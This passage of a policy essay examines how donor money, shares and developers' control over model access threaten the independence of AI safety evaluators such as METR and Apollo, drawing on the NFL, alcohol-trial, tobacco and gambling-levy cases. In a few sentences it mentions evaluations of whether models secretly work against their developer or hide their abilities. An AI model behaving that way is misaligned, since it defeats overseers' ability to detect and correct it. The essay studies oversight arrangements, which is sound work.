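**Influence over findings.** METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published an updated review, explained how it differed from the original, and kept the original public. Keeping its first criticism online suggests that METR was not afraid of Anthropic.

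But METR was criticising an argument, which harms a company much less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to release. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR doubted the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That view may well be correct, but a finding that delayed a profitable product would be a harder test of METR's independence.

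**Shared interest.** Bass is on firmer ground here, although his numbers need correcting. The $7.7 billion matches the upper limit of Forbes's estimate, so the true figure could be much lower. Even at the maximum, the shares are probably not most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If the $10.1 billion in its filing included the Anthropic stake at about $500 million, its other assets were worth $9.6 billion:

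- $7.7 billion ÷ ($7.7 billion + $9.6 billion) = 45%

This figure is rough because the filing is older than the valuation. It still suggests that if Anthropic became worthless, Good Ventures would lose much of its wealth but have billions of dollars left.

METR's connection to Good Ventures is also less clear than Bass suggested. METR's first large grant, about $17 million, came through a group of donors called the Audacious Project, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's list of funders includes the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. However, the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which could pass on money from donors METR does not name.

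The easiest link to trace is through Tallinn, whom Bass's post does not mention. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for its recommendations. The fund is unlikely to be METR's main source of money, though. METR raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). That is more than twice what the fund gave to all its grantees in 2025.

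Bass had better evidence about journalism. Coefficient's records list two direct grants, totaling $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says its donors have no control over its reporting.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied to Bass that the Anthropic shares had not gone to Coefficient. He told Semafor the same month, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Moskovitz said he received "no personal benefit" from the shares. Both men answered a narrower charge than Bass had made. Moskovitz's foundation has more to give when Anthropic does well, even if he doesn't profit himself, and Coefficient advises on how to spend the foundation's money whether or not Coefficient owns the shares.

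Personal ties could also affect people's judgement, though they do not favour Anthropic alone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, and its staff have included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

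Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after the dispute began, states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this test, since it has no reported shares in Anthropic and takes no money from the company. A stricter test would also examine an evaluator's funders. METR might still pass, but it would first have to publish how much each funder gives.

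### Many small donors with one employer

The staff pledges raise a subtler worry, that Anthropic employees could together tilt the whole field without anyone at the company telling them where to give. They read the same internal discussions, may ask the same advisers where to donate, and own shares in the same company, so they could separately make similar choices. This could happen even though an employee who gives $40,000 to a nonprofit has no power over it.

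Suppose 100 donors who own shares in AI companies give $40,000 each, and two projects need $2 million each. One would build software that catches misbehaving models before they harm customers, and the other would study how governments could enforce a halt to the training of larger models. If 65 donors choose the software and 35 choose the study, the software gets $2.6 million and the study gets $1.4 million, which is too little for it to start. No donor tried to stop the study, but a moderate shared preference for the software was enough to leave it short of money. Pooling the money would help only if the people running the pool chose projects by a standard other than the donors' wishes.

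Many people join a developer like Anthropic because they believe the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. They would naturally value research that such a company can use, and might do so even if they owned no shares. Transformer also reports that would-be buyers have struggled to find employees willing to sell shares, and that many staff seem to think the company is undervalued. The employees most confident in Anthropic may therefore end up with the most money to donate.

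Tallinn's giving is evidence against a simple link between donors' shares and their grants. He invested in Anthropic early, yet his funding priorities, such as speed limits on AI, could reduce the company's profits. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may give to its critics because they have seen its faults from inside. But Tallinn is one unusually independent investor who doesn't work for the company. Totals of staff donations by topic would be much better evidence, and they would be easy to compile if the advisers who help employees give were willing to publish them without names.

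### Selling, stepping aside and disclosing

Selling the shares is the most direct remedy. If the fund with 60% in AI shares sold half of them and bought unrelated assets, it would lose 15% instead of 30% in the same crash. But selling can also mean missing very large gains. If Good Ventures had sold its Anthropic stake for $500 million in 2025, it could have missed as much as $7.2 billion in growth, several times what all philanthropic funders were expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

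A fund could sell its shares over several years on a schedule announced in advance, such as a fifth of the holding every January. The schedule would also avoid any suspicion that the fund was trading on its grantees' findings. Without one, if a grantee privately told the fund about a serious flaw in Anthropic's newest model and the fund then sold its shares before the news came out, it might be guilty of insider trading.

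A blind trust, in which an independent manager handles investments without telling the owner what they are, would achieve less. Moskovitz and Tuna know which shares they gave to their foundation, so they could reasonably assume that the trust still held those shares unless the manager had orders to sell. If the manager did have such orders, most of the benefit would come from the sale.

Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest step aside from a decision, works better for personal ties than for a foundation's wealth. An official married to an Anthropic executive can leave the room while colleagues discuss a study of Anthropic. But if Tuna and Moskovitz both left, Makan would be the only Good Ventures board member remaining, and the foundation would still own the same shares. For grants that directly concern Anthropic, Coefficient could give the decision and a fixed budget to an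 outside panel whose members own no AI shares.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have shortened the argument over METR. Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and purpose, so anyone can see how much Epoch depends on Coefficient. METR gives most of its funders' names without amounts. If METR added the amounts, and Good Ventures published the value of its AI shares once a year, readers could estimate METR's indirect exposure, but they would still have to judge whether that exposure had changed a finding.

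Donors with opposed interests offer a different kind of protection, as the Health Effects Institute showed with car makers and their regulator. Truly opposed donors are hard to find in AI. An owner of OpenAI shares and an owner of Anthropic shares would disagree about a study that ranked the two companies' safety records, but both could lose from a study that persuaded governments to halt the training of larger models. An insurer that pays for accidents would have more reason to welcome the second study. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to examine it, said that pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better. METR already receives some government money, from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Neither body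 owns shares in a developer, although the British government wants the industry to grow.

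## Conditions donors attach, and control through access to models

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and other former staff of the Alignment Project had started a month earlier. Coefficient Giving describes this as its largest AI safety grant in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution can count on $108 million but will get the other $52 million, about a third of the total, only if it hires well enough and needs the computing power.

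These conditions are mild. A laboratory that plans for 60 researchers but finds only 20 can't sensibly spend the money meant for 60, and Coefficient would be careless to hand it over. Staff numbers and computing bills are easy to check, and neither depends on what the research finds. Resolution says it may produce evidence of why alignment is hard instead of progress towards it, and it could receive the full $160 million either way. But its announcement doesn't give a hiring target or name who will decide whether Resolution has met one.

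Coefficient has a stronger hold on Resolution because it is Resolution's only funder. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once its methods have shown some success, but until then it would have to close if Coefficient did not renew its funding. Coefficient's policy of encouraging its best grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries makes this kind of dependence more common. It recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that sum, so Coefficient probably pays in yearly instalments. If Coefficient stopped after the first, Epoch would have to shrink quickly.

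### Stewardship and control

Most donor conditions deal with one of six subjects, and a condition on any of them can be harmless or can give the donor control of the research.

| Subject | Ordinary stewardship | Transfer of control |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The fund must spend the gift on AI safety research | The fund may study only remedies that the donor sells |
| Timing | The next tranche follows a financial report or a hiring target | The next tranche follows the donor's reading of the results |
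| Choice of grantee | The donor's own employees may not apply | The donor may turn down a particular applicant |
| Publication | The donor has 30 days to point out private data or dangerous details | The donor must approve the text |
| Public credit | The fund names its donors and the size of their gifts | The donor decides how the fund describes the gift |
| Withdrawal | The donor may leave after fraud, or with a year's notice | The donor may stop paying at any time for any reason |

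A useful test of a condition is whether a grantee could meet it whatever its research found. Resolution's hiring target passes this test, but a donor's right to approve the text of a paper does not. Limits on purpose need a further check, because they can exclude questions the donor doesn't want studied even if grantees can report any result. For example, a fund restricted to "making advanced models safer to deploy" could let its grantees publish freely for years without ever paying for a study of whether developers should deploy those models.

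### The football league and the brain study

In 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau, the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million for brain research to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The money was to pass through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private funds for the agency. The research agreement barred the league from taking part in choosing grantees.

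Three years later the NIH awarded a major study of football and brain disease to a researcher who had criticised the league, and the league backed out of paying for it. Democratic staff on a US House committee investigated, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said they had confirmed that the league improperly used its gift as leverage to steer money away from a critic, according to *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study* on the league's website. The league rejected the allegations.

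The committee's Republican leaders focused more on the agency's conduct. They sent a 21-page letter asking a government inspector general to review whether NIH officials had followed proper procedures, as Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru (2016) reported in *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*. The letter suggested that those officials had involved the league's representatives throughout. If the letter is right, the firewall had failed before the league objected to anyone, though this does not excuse the league.

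The NFL couldn't choose the scientist, but it used its power to withdraw and declined to pay the one the NIH had chosen. The partnership was due to expire at the end of August 2017 with $16 million unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017).

The league eventually gave the rest of the money to brain research. It sent $7.65 million to a Defense Department programme on concussion and the same amount to a study of head injuries at 18 sites, according to the NFL's announcement. The National Institute on Aging got $2.25 million, which included an extra $1 million from the league. These were serious projects, and the NIH ran or already funded two of the three recipients, but now the league chose them. The Foundation for the NIH already held part of the money for ageing research, and the league had it redirected.

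The agreement should have included a rule that money belongs to the recipient once it arrives, with anything left over staying there for the same purpose, and a ban on withholding payment for a single study. The league could then have avoided paying one critic only by leaving the partnership and abandoning every project at once. Few donors will hand over $30 million on the first day, so a realistic version would have the donor pay for each year in advance.

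### The alcohol trial

The football agreement at least allowed the NIH to choose a scientist the donor disliked. In a later case, before any open competition, officials at an NIH institute chose a scientist and a study design that donors would like.

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to test whether one drink a day protects the heart. Five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) agreed to provide about two-thirds of its $100 million cost, according to *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020). The NIH's alcohol institute committed $20 million over ten years, according to BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018).

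Two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Over the next year and a half, they and institute officials held calls, meetings and dinners with the industry. Mitchell and colleagues found in emails the NIH later released that companies and their trade bodies had discussed 14 aspects of the trial, including whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, how to present unfavourable results, and whether to put trial sites in countries that mattered to a particular company. One executive asked whether to consider a narrower age range. In an email quoted by Scientific American, staff and researchers discussed assuring the industry that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

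The trial enrolled its first participant in February 2018. The NIH suspended it on 10 May, when 105 of a planned 7,800 people had joined, according to the trade magazine DAIC (2018). By then the *New York Times* had reported on the emails. A working group of advisers to the NIH's director found that institute staff had steered the funding to a researcher they had chosen. Outside reviewers said the trial had too few patients and too little follow-up to assess cancer, and that its main measure left out heart failure, so it might have found benefits while missing harms. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) reports that the group said the early contact with industry cast doubt on the credibility of the results. The NIH ended the trial in June, after spending more than $15 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'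 *Alcohol Industry Funds Government Study*.

The researchers stand by their scientific decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the companies paid to advance their commercial interests, but Mitchell's team worked mostly from correspondence with officials and had few internal company documents to show what executives wanted. The criticism of the design is stronger evidence, because a trial too short to detect cancer is a poor test of whether drinking is safe, whatever anyone's motives were.

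Keeping donors out of the choice of grantee would have come too late to help, because the companies' control came from the design of the study. They hardly had to press for anything, since officials believed the trial couldn't go ahead without their money. A better agreement would have barred prospective donors from talking to the scientists or the staff until independent reviewers had approved a published design. Donors could then have accepted or refused the study as it stood.

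The NIH already had rules against this sort of fundraising, and its investigators found that a small number of employees had broken them, so the ban would also have needed a way to detect violations. The *New York Times* uncovered the contacts partly through freedom of information requests. A private charity that funds AI safety research is not normally subject to such requests, so it would have to publish a log of its meetings with donors to give outsiders a similar chance of discovering improper contacts.

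### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but the pledge limited the research to "tobacco harm reduction". A study of higher tobacco taxes, for example, fell outside that purpose. This restriction made the company even less likely than the drinks companies to face an awkward study.

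The pledge agreement should have named the problem without specifying the remedy. A purpose such as "reducing deaths from smoking" would have allowed research on both e-cigarettes and taxes, and the foundation's own board could have divided the money between them. Similar wording would suit AI safety funding. A developer that sells monitoring software might prefer to fund "better monitoring of AI agents", but a separate fund should ask for work on "preventing serious harm by AI agents", which also covers limits on where companies may use them.

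Another weakness of the agreement was that the company and the foundation could amend it without anyone else's consent, and in 2020 they weakened its promise of independence. A foundation that gets all its income from one donor cannot easily refuse such a change. The agreement could have required the consent of an outsider with no stake in the money, such as a court-appointed trustee. In 2023 the company ended the pledge years early with a final payment, so the foundation had accepted the narrow purpose without getting the full term of funding in return.

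### Why access can outweigh money

If a developer withdraws $2 million from a study of cyber-attacks, a foundation can pay instead, and the researchers may not have to change their plan. But no foundation can supply the unreleased model they were studying if the developer withdraws it.

Developers' control over access to their models matters less when researchers use a model as a tool. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI models to help with mathematical reasoning, and if one developer cut it off, it could buy access to a rival's model. But a researcher who wants to know whether a company's newest model hides its abilities can get access only from that company.

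Social Science One, a project to study Facebook's effect on elections, showed how much influence a company can have over research it doesn't fund when it is the only supplier of the data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up the project in 2018. A politically mixed group of foundations paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organised independent peer review. Facebook could not choose which scholars won grants or require its approval of their papers. The project would have done well on almost every criterion that Cohen and colleagues proposed for tobacco research.

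But the scholars needed Facebook's data, and the company did not deliver most of what it had promised. Facebook said it was struggling to reconcile the release with privacy law. This was a fair concern, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal had begun when an academic collected users' data and passed it on. In August 2019 the foundations gave the company until the end of September to provide the data. It missed the deadline, and they withdrew.

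Facebook released a much larger dataset in early 2020, covering tens of millions of web links that people had shared. In 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the dataset's numbers did not match other figures from the company, and Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users. Scholars had already spent months on the incomplete data. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders could not inspect the company's systems to check.

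Facebook's owner, now called Meta, allowed much closer contact in its studies of the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of outside academics who worked with Meta's researchers. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. In one experiment, thousands of users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. The change had no significant effect on their political polarisation.

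Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison watched the project as an independent observer. He judged the research rigorous, but in the journal *Science* in 2023 he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company's systems recorded. The academics could ask only for data they knew about, so they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was worth requesting.

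Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news that users saw. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Meta had announced such measures at the time, but a reader who assumed the results applied to the algorithm in an ordinary month could still be misled, even though the academics had controlled the paper's wording. An AI developer could create the same problem by changing a model's safeguards between an outside test and the model's release.

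### Testing contracts and computing credits

The AI Safety Fund at first supported only research on deployed models, which avoided most of these problems but excluded studies that needed special access. Researchers who want access to unreleased models have to accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of these terms from its contracts with outside testers.

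Testers could use their work for research and publication only after OpenAI had reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The contract treated its own terms, the testers' work and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A model stayed "non-public" until OpenAI released it to the general public. If a tester found a flaw so serious that OpenAI cancelled the release, the evidence would therefore remain confidential unless OpenAI agreed otherwise.

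OpenAI said it used its review to protect confidential information and check facts, and that no payment ever depended on the results. It allowed several outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to publish reports on its models. But a tester who expected OpenAI to refuse approval might cut a paragraph before sending the draft, and nobody outside would know the paragraph had existed.

OpenAI offers to pay its testers in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. Credits are worth their list price to a researcher but may cost the developer much less. They can't be used for salaries or for a competitor's models. Suppose a university receives $1 million in credits from one developer and $200,000 in cash from a foundation. It has a strong incentive to study that developer's models in ways that use a lot of computing and few people, even if it had planned something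 else. A fund could turn down the credits and pay list price, which would leave researchers free to choose models but make each study more expensive.

A company can close the accounts of researchers who pay to use its public models if they break its rules. Safety tests often look like misuse because the tester is trying to make the model do something dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a 2024 open letter in which researchers asked AI companies for legal and technical protection for good-faith testing.

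The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives the most direct evidence that access can influence what researchers write. METR and Redwood had other sources of money, but they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that OpenAI removed non-public information and that the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. The researchers said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and praised the access they eventually got. To their credit, they disclosed the pressure, but it is hard to see how a better funding arrangement would have removed it.

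### The promises of embedded evaluators

After the break-in, Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists set out what they thought such access required. They wanted evaluators to see the same systems and data as senior staff doing comparable work, and to speak to employees privately. They also wanted evaluators to control what they published, subject only to a time-limited redaction process with narrow grounds, such as security and privacy. Finally, they asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

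Later that month the leading developers signed a document at the White House pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The document did not specify how. Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators, and as late as 5 October both wanted strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic later said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. This rule may be reasonable for evaluators with no record of handling secrets, but it also means that a new evaluator must earn the company's trust before it can publish freely.

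One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator would then have only one company to please, much like a fund with a single donor.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
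|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
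| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its evidence. Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which an evaluator bound to keep its contract confidential could not have told them.

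OpenAI has kept more control over the scope of the work. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will mainly check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an engineer outside the list could not discuss doubts about a training run with Apollo in private. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about pre-approved staff, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

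OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees who were closely involved in the METR investigation. The stated reason was how they had shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" from which the company was retreating. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how it handled the last set of outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

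OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to interview more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The evaluators do get access that outsiders normally lack, including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A cautious company might reasonably begin with short trials. But OpenAI decides whether and when to expand them, which gives a group hoping for broader access in 2027 a reason to be tactful in 2026.

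Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter says an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Those groups would not have Accenture's financial conflict, but they would still need Anthropic's permission for access.

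### Terms for a sound gift agreement

A developer that gives both money and access to a separate fund should sign one agreement covering both, since a promise about grants is worth little if the company can refuse the data. The cases suggest these terms:

| Term | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| Extra payments depend only on facts that both sides can check, such as staff numbers, and an outsider settles disputes | Resolution |
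| The donor pays each year in advance, cannot withhold money for a single study, and cannot redirect what is left | Football league |
| Donors do not discuss a study's design with staff or applicants before independent review, and the fund publishes a log of all contacts | Alcohol trial |
| The purpose names a problem instead of a remedy, and nobody can weaken the firewall without an independent trustee's consent | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
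| The developer lists the models, data and staff it will make available, with delivery dates | Social Science One |
| The fund's own engineers may inspect what data exist, and the developer reports any change to the system during a study | Meta election studies |
| The developer has 30 days to request redactions on listed grounds, an outside arbiter decides, and the paper marks every cut | OpenAI's testing contracts |
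| Grantees may publish the terms of their access and speak to staff without the developer present | Embedded evaluators |

Developers will object most to the outside arbiter and the engineers' inspections, because both expose trade secrets to more people. The arbiter could be a single lawyer or retired judge bound to secrecy, and the engineers could work on the developer's premises and take nothing away. If a company still refused, the public would have to take its description of its data on trust.

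The agreement also needs a penalty for late or missing access. When Facebook failed to deliver, the foundations behind Social Science One could only withdraw their own money, which hurt the scholars without penalizing Facebook. An AI developer could instead deposit $5 million with a bank when it signs. If the promised model or data were more than 90 days late, the bank would pay that money to the fund, which could spend it on research that did not need the developer's help.

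## Compulsory contributions set by law

Even a well-drafted gift agreement binds only a developer that chooses to sign it. A levy is compulsory, so a company that dislikes a study still owes the same amount the next year. If the hypothetical Alder Fund got its money from a levy, its director could pay for the fraud study in October without worrying about the donor's decision in December.

Companies can still lobby for a lower rate or for repeal, but this is a poor way to punish a researcher because it can take years and, if it succeeds, also cuts funding for work the companies like. Much of the power that donors lose passes to the government, which decides who pays, how much goes to research and which body awards the grants.

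Cohen and colleagues thought a levy could be very independent but would be hard to introduce. Britain's gambling levy is consistent with both points. Parliament created the power to impose it in the Gambling Act 2005, but ministers did not use that power until 20 years later, through the *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025*.

### The gambling levy

Before April 2025, Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, required operators to give money each year to at least one organisation working on research, education or treatment. The Commission describes the amounts as voluntary, so an operator could choose both the sum and the recipient. Much of the money went through the charity GambleAware, which gave the University of Bristol £4 million over five years for a research centre. An independent panel assessed the universities' bids against published criteria, which provided a respectable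 firewall between the operators and the choice of university. But an operator could still give GambleAware less the following year.

Critics objected to both the amount of research and its focus. Heather Wardle, a gambling researcher at the University of Glasgow, said her subject had been "under-resourced and overlooked" for too long. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that bookmakers promoted the idea of "responsible gambling", largely through organisations willing to take their money, and that this idea directs attention to the gambler's behaviour and away from addictive products. Critics of tobacco funding had made much the same complaint about research topics. The piece doesn't count studies by subject, so it is weak evidence of how far the donations skewed the research.

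The levy replaced these donations on 6 April 2025. Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates.

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software companies | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
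| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and machine companies | 0.1% |

An online casino that kept £50 million would owe £550,000. The National Lottery is exempt, and nobody has to pay a bill of less than £10.

Ian Murray (2025), a culture minister, told Parliament in December that the gambling levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the country's research councils, and the rest goes to the Gambling Commission. UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* gives the research share for 2025-26 as £22.1 million, slightly less than 20% of £120 million.

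The UK government promised that the industry would have no say in how the money is spent. The early choice of topics is consistent with that. UKRI has paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, on topics bookmakers would probably not have chosen, including marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and the commercial causes of gambling harm. UKRI has also set up 19 research partnerships and a national centre, which Wardle leads, but most of this work is too new to have produced findings.

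Ministers have a say in the levy through the culture department, which directs its collection and can change the rates by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. The department is also responsible for gambling policy, and LabourList accuses it of favouring the industry over consumers. UKRI separates ministers from decisions on individual research grants, but it also pays for researchers to work inside government departments, including one studying gambling advertising in the culture department. This arrangement should get evidence to officials quickly, though a researcher working alongside them may find it awkward to tell them that their policy has failed.

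Complaints so far have come from both sides. In April 2026, LabourList objected that the government's health improvement office had refused prevention money to independent charities on vague grounds, while accepting older charities with reserves built up from industry donations. The office has since added seven groups to its list, on 6 November, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). One of them, Gambling with Lives, was founded by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide and is not friendly to the industry.

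Racing Post's *Get ready for a tidal wave of junk science* makes the opposite complaint, that £10 million of levy money went to a centre whose head has "strongly pronounced views" against betting. The worry is reasonable, even though the newspaper covers a sport that depends on betting, because a researcher with no financial conflict can still want a particular answer. UKRI could address both complaints by requiring grantees to register their methods in advance and share their data, and by giving reasons when it rejects applicants. Neither critic alleges that a company has used its levy payments to influence a grant.

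### What American politicians have proposed for AI

American politicians have proposed several charges on AI companies for the effects of their products, but none guarantees any money for outside safety research. The only measure aimed specifically at safety research is a tax credit, which would go to the developers.

| Measure | Status | Who pays | Money for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | law, in force from 1 January 2027 | developers with revenue above $500 million | none |
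| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | policy plan from September 2025 | leading AI companies, by a method still undecided | possible, with no fixed share |
| Senator Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Senate bill from June 2026 | AI companies with receipts above $200 million, in shares | none |
| Tax credit for safety research | proposal by an advocacy group | taxpayers, through lower tax bills for companies | yes, on topics the companies choose |

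Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of running a new state office, which will receive their reports of safety incidents and summaries of their risk assessments. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. (The act leaves open whether the shares are equal or depend on size.)

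The office can't use this fee to fund a university, because the fee may cover only the cost of administering the act. The office's yearly summary of incidents, which starts in 2028, may give researchers some help, but the underlying reports are exempt from New York's public records law. The act also gives outsiders no right to examine a model. Even so, it establishes that a state can make payment a condition of operating there, and a future legislature could add a research charge to the same bill.

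Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona released a plan for a federal trust fund on 17 September 2025 (Axios, *Mark Kelly*, 2025). The fund would spend mainly on training workers and on energy and water systems. Kelly writes in *AI for America* that it "can provide resources for research" on responsible AI and could support government agencies that attack new models to find their weaknesses. Safety research would be eligible, but it would compete with apprenticeships and power lines, which many more voters support. Kelly leaves the revenue source open, suggesting charges on power and water use, on profits from AI-driven advertising, or on windfalls. He gave no specific date for a bill, according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*.

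Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further on 18 June 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each large AI company would issue enough new shares to give the public half of the company. A firm with 100 million shares would have to create another 100 million and hand them over. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the estimated value in its title. The fund could distribute 5% a year:

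- 5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

The bill reserves this money to pay Americans directly and support their living standards, including health care, education and housing. It does not set aside even a thousandth of the money for safety research. That would be $350 million, well over half of what the ten philanthropic funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave in 2025.

Sanders's bill might do more to get safety researchers access to models than to fund them. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and put representatives on company boards, with public safety among their official goals. Those directors could press a developer to let outside researchers study an unreleased model. But the government and every voter would also have a financial stake in the value of AI companies, which is what troubles critics of the OpenAI Foundation. If a safety finding lowered that value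 by 10%, a $1,000 yearly payment would fall to $900.

### A tax credit for the companies' own research

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a tax break instead of a charge. It points to OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing budget to a superalignment team and disbanded the team within a year. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for companies that increase their spending on safety and security research. Companies would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

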